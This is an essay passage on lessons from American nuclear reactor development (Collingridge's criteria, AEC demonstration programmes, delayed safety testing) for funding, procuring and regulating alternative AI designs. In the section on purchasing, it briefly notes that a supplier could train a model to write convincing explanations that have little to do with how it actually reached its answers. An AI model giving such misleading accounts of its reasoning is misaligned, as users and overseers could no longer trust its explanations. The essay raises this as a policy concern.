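Collingridge, who published a book on the control of nuclear power in 1983, looked for four signs that a technology would be hard to correct: large units, long lead times, high capital costs and dependence on specialized infrastructure. He found them in prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. The American reactors of the late 1960s also had all four.

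Long lead times were expensive because utilities had to guess demand years ahead. Gillespie and colleagues report that American electricity demand grew by 7.4% a year before the 1973 oil embargo and by 2.9% a year after 1975. A utility that planned for the first rate and got the second would end up with 53% more capacity than it needed if its plants took ten years to build, and 14% more if they took three.

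Collingridge also described a "hedging circle", in which planners build extra capacity because they fear shortages more than surpluses. Consumers get used to the extra supply and use more, which seems to confirm the demand forecast, so the planners order more of the only technology that is ready. Companies that build AI data centres because they fear running short of computing power could end up in the same circle.

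By these criteria, adopting a new type of layer is easy to reverse, while committing to ever-larger data centres is hard. But the criteria miss one of AI's main dangers, which is that nobody can recall a model once it has been released for anyone to download. Such a model shows none of the four signs, because it is small, quick to copy and able to run on ordinary chips.

The reactor history also suggests that being easy to reverse can hurt a technology. The AEC could easily close the Hallam and Piqua reactors because they were small and few people depended on them. Light water survived its failures because it had large plants and many customers. A government that wants small, reversible trials has to keep them from being the first thing it cuts.

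Genus and Stirling also point out that Collingridge wanted the people a technology affects to have a say, but did not explain how to identify them or give them influence over powerful interests. They add that small, cautious steps are poorly suited to problems such as climate change, which may call for fast and sweeping action.

### Growing faster than the lessons arrived

Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse argued that the American industry scaled up its reactors before it could learn from the errors of smaller ones. In *The demise of nuclear energy*, they blamed political institutions that never thoroughly debated the strategy, and concluded that the public would have kept its confidence in nuclear power if officials had made different safety decisions early on.

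Larger reactors posed a different safety problem. In the mid-1960s, the AEC's advisers realized that the melted core of a large reactor might break through its containment. Safety then depended much more on preventing a meltdown, and therefore on emergency cooling that had not been tested.

Slower growth in reactor size would probably have led to more deaths from coal. Suppose the AEC had allowed no plant more than twice as large as the largest that had run for a year, and each plant took six years to build. Starting from 200 megawatts in 1968, the first 926-megawatt plant would have opened in 1988, about 15 years after plants of that size actually did. Utilities could have built more small reactors in the meantime, but they would probably still have burned more coal. At the death rates compiled by Our World in Data, generating 100 terawatt-hours from coal instead of nuclear power causes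 about 2,500 more deaths. A limit that let plants triple or quadruple in size at each step might have been a better compromise. The AEC did set a limit in 1973, at 3,800 megawatts of heat, but this was about the size of the largest reactors already on order.

Waiting also helps only if someone passes on what the early plants reveal. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor came from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's. The operators cut back the emergency cooling, as those at Three Mile Island later did, but the Davis-Besse reactor was at low power and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. Engineers at the manufacturer saw the danger and wrote memos about it, but the operators at Three Mile Island had not received a warning by the time of their accident, eighteen months after the incident at Davis-Besse.

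### The AEC's attempt at diversity

The American government tried to keep its options open. Gillespie and colleagues list two dozen experimental power reactors that started up by 1970, and 14 of them were not light-water reactors. The AEC's Power Demonstration Reactor Program then helped utilities build larger plants through invitations with differing terms.

| Invitation | What the AEC offered | Light-water plants | Other plants |
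|---|---|---|---|
| First, January 1955 | Research, and fuel for seven years | Yankee Rowe, Dresden | Hallam, Fermi |
| Second, September 1955 (small plants) | To pay for and own the reactor | Elk River, La Crosse | Piqua |
| Third, January 1957 | Much the same as the first | Big Rock Point, Pathfinder, San Onofre | Carolinas-Virginia, Peach Bottom |
| Modified third, August 1962 | Research worth up to 10% of the plant's cost | Connecticut Yankee | None |

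Dresden's owners withdrew from the programme during negotiations and paid for the plant themselves. The AEC signed contracts for two designs that nobody built. One was a sodium-cooled, heavy-water-moderated reactor for Alaska, which the AEC dropped after two years of study.

Light water won even though five rival designs got a trial, partly because the trials came late. Four of the five rivals were finished in 1962 or 1963, so utilities had barely begun to see how they performed when General Electric sold Oyster Creek in December 1963. The AEC had also changed its aim by then, and its 1962 invitation was for large plants using proven technologies, which in practice meant light water.

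The AEC also expected too much of first attempts. Allen found that the AEC did not distinguish research projects from demonstrations, and recommended separating them. An experiment succeeds if engineers learn why something broke, but a demonstration has to convince customers. The Hallam and Piqua reactors served as both, so each fault counted as a commercial failure.

Hardly any rival design got a second attempt. Suppose a sound design has a 50% chance of failing its first large trial because of a fixable fault. A funder who stops after one failure will discard half of all sound designs. If a second trial has the same odds and the faults are unrelated, a funder who pays for two will discard a quarter. Some of the money for second trials will go to hopeless designs. But the AEC had already paid for most of the learning at Hallam, and then had no later plant in which to use it.

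Ownership may have mattered too. According to Touran, the AEC owned the Piqua reactor and sold the city steam at the price of steam from coal. The city could buy the plant after five years, but had little to lose by declining. When the control rods stuck, it was up to Milton Shaw at the AEC to decide what to do, and he had already given up on the design and worried about projects "that have a life after death". Ownership can't be the whole explanation, though, because Fermi failed even though private owners paid for it.

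The programme did have a benefit because, as Allen notes, so many reactors were under development that the failure of one did not disrupt the whole effort. The other designs protected the AEC against a failure of light water that never occurred.

### A gas-cooled reactor by order of Congress

Touran writes that the Experimental Gas-Cooled Reactor, which Congress had ordered for Oak Ridge, suffered from a team with little commitment to it. A history by Oak Ridge National Laboratory complicates this account. When the laboratory lost its main work on a nuclear-powered aircraft in 1957, its engineers asked to finish the molten-salt reactor they were building for that project, as a step towards reactors for ships and power stations. The AEC refused, allowed only a small molten-salt programme, and insisted that most of the staff move to gas cooling, so Congress's order for one alternative to light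 water took engineers away from another.

The engineers seem to have taken to the new work quickly. Few of them knew anything about civilian power stations, but in about four months they studied the subject and designed a 225-megawatt plant. They concluded that gas-cooled reactors could compete with pressurized-water ones. The physicist A. M. Perry later called this the most exciting and productive period of his career.

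But they would not build the prototype themselves. Outside contractors designed it, the Tennessee Valley Authority was to run it, and Oak Ridge advised. This division of responsibility may explain the lack of commitment better than the order from Congress does. The plant also had two purposes. According to the *Experimental Gas-Cooled Reactor Preliminary Hazards Summary Report*, it was to demonstrate power production at 25 megawatts and have room for eight experimental loops through its core.

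A badly run trial can do a design more harm than no trial at all. The cancellation of the Oak Ridge reactor in 1966 affected how people saw other gas-cooled reactors. That February, a British member of Parliament asked what the government was doing to sell its own design to the Americans after the cancellation. The question also referred to the "failure" of the helium-cooled reactors at Peach Bottom and in Colorado (Hansard, 1966), although neither had yet produced any electricity.

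### Did countries with more designs do better?

DeLeon (1979) compared six national reactor programmes in *Advanced Technology and Public Policy* and found that developing several designs seemed the most effective way to get an efficient one. The United States, the Soviet Union and West Germany all did this and ended up with reactors they could build in quantity. Britain and France concentrated on gas-graphite reactors and, in DeLeon's judgement, failed. Canada, however, succeeded with a single design.

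Six countries are too few to prove much. If the four successes had occurred at random, there would have been a one-in-five chance that they included all three countries with several designs. DeLeon also attributes success to close cooperation between developers, manufacturers and utilities, which Canada had and Britain lacked.

Trying several designs did not guarantee safety either. The Soviet Union developed at least six, demonstrated four and settled on two, the pressurized-water reactor and a water-cooled graphite type. Safer operation was supposed to be one of the graphite type's advantages, but a reactor of that type later exploded at Chernobyl. A government that compares several designs still needs a good test for the property it cares about.

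West Germany's experience is more encouraging. Its 1957 plan called for five demonstration reactors, including a high-temperature gas-cooled one. German utilities still bought light-water reactors, but German work on gas cooling eventually led to the reactors that China tested in 2023. Because the benefit of keeping this option open came decades later and went largely to another country, governments have good reason to share the cost.

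### Paying for rival AI designs

The British programme Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed, already supports alternatives to ordinary language models, as does Canadian and German funding for LawZero. At the rental price used earlier, LawZero's full C$300 million would pay for about one training run of 10²⁶ operations, with nothing left for staff. It could instead pay for about ten runs of 10²⁵ or a hundred of 10²⁴, which is enough for serious trials below the largest scale. The AEC spent an average of about $670 million a year (in 2010 dollars) on civilian reactor research between 1954 and 1972, and most of its rival designs still got only one large trial.

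The reactor history suggests that funders of alternative AI architectures should pay for a second attempt when the first fails for a fixable reason, and should say beforehand what result would end their support. It also suggests backing teams that already believe in a design and letting them build it themselves. LawZero is closer to this kind of team than a large AI company would be if a government ordered it to develop a design it did not want.

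Governments often choose technologies badly, as Henderson argued about the AGR. But Britain's expensive mistake was to order a series of full-size stations based on figures that few outsiders could check. Paying for several small trials and publishing the results requires much less foresight. Genus and Stirling think Collingridge's approach favours creating and preserving alternatives over picking winners. Officials may, however, become attached to one of the alternatives, as Shaw did to the breeder.

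Variety can also slow useful work. A method for inspecting transformers may work on the models of every company that uses them, but each unfamiliar design may need new methods. Britain's three versions of the AGR caused a similar problem. A sensible way to limit the delay is to change only the feature under test and keep the same data, chips and software as ordinary models. This also makes the results easier to interpret, though it rules out the most radical designs.

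A rival architecture that succeeds could be more dangerous than one that fails. If a publicly funded design needed a tenth of the computing power, many more groups could afford to train a powerful model, and the model could fall below the computing thresholds in AI laws. Companies might also copy the efficient part and leave out the part that made the design safer.

This is a serious objection to funding variety for its own sake. It is weaker against work on readable circuits or on labelling the sources of training data, because that work aims at the safety property itself. Funders could also require a safety review before a team publishes its weights or the details of a large gain in efficiency. These reviews should be narrow, because secrecy makes results harder to check.

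### Computing power for outsiders

University researchers can think of new designs but usually can't afford to test them at a large enough scale to convince others. Some governments therefore provide computing power. The United States has been piloting a National AI Research Resource since January 2024. Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 AI chips that became fully operational in 2025.

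If each of those chips does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the whole machine could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about five days, 10²⁵ in 53 days, and 10²⁶ in nearly a year and a half. Researchers could therefore use Isambard-AI to test whether a new design keeps its advantage as it grows, but only if one team got the whole machine for days or weeks. Dividing it among hundreds of projects helps more researchers but limits each of them to small experiments.

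The AEC offered something similar in its Materials Testing Reactor in Idaho, where engineers could expose materials to radiation before building a reactor from them. It was open to work on many designs, but Touran recounts that the Navy's engineers used it to test parts for *Nautilus* and that researchers tested fuels for Shippingport there. A shared facility can help the leading design most, because that design has the most people ready to use it.

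Committees that award computing time could cause a similar lock-in by favouring proposals with a record of good results, since nearly all such results come from established methods. Reserving perhaps a fifth of the time for unusual designs would help, as would paying programmers to adapt software for them. Neither measure would help designs that run badly on GPUs, because those would need different machines.

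### Buying what outsiders can check

Purchasing affected the choice of reactor more than research grants did. The Navy's orders made the light-water reactor the leading design, and later orders from utilities entrenched it. A government that buys AI for tax offices, hospitals and courts could use its orders to reward safer designs.

A buyer can best keep alternatives open by specifying a property rather than a design. For example, a hospital could ask for probabilities that match how often a diagnosis is right. If the system assigns an 80% probability to each of 1,000 diagnoses, about 800 should be correct, and the hospital can check this regardless of which network produced the numbers. A requirement for a readable explanation is harder to enforce, because a supplier could train a model to write convincing explanations that have little to do with how it reached its answers.

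Purchasing rules can also exclude newcomers by accident. The Euratom agreement of 1958 was limited to reactor types that were already well advanced. This seemed prudent, but it shut out most alternatives to light-water reactors. A rule requiring AI suppliers to have years of commercial experience would have the same effect. Agencies could instead accept results from independent tests and use unfamiliar systems first on work where mistakes are easy to correct.

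Government orders matter most before one design dominates the market, since in Arthur's model a late subsidy has to be much larger to change the outcome. But government is only one customer among many, so a small premium for safety might support a specialist supplier without changing what the largest companies build.

### Testing before each increase in scale

In the early 1960s the AEC began work on the Loss-of-Fluid Test, a small reactor in Idaho where engineers would deliberately let the coolant escape to give emergency cooling a proper test. The first such test with a working nuclear core took place in December 1978, when the United States already had about 70 commercial reactors running. The accident at Three Mile Island happened less than four months later.

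No rule required utilities to wait for the results. For AI, a regulator could require developers to finish a set of tests after each tenfold increase in training computation before starting the next. The smaller runs are quick, so the delay would be far shorter than the 15 years in the reactor example. Developers should run the same tests on rival designs, because some may become dangerous at a different size than transformers do.

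A rule based on computation alone would miss models that improve through better data or reinforcement learning. Tests at fixed intervals, or after a large jump in measured ability, would cover those models.

A company that pauses while its competitors continue will fall behind. At the pace METR measured, its competitors' models could complete tasks about 21% longer after a one-month pause. Few companies would repeatedly volunteer for that, so the rule would have to apply to all the leading developers. The AEC had the power to impose such a rule on American reactors, because nobody could build one without its permit, but it kept issuing permits while its own test was years behind schedule.
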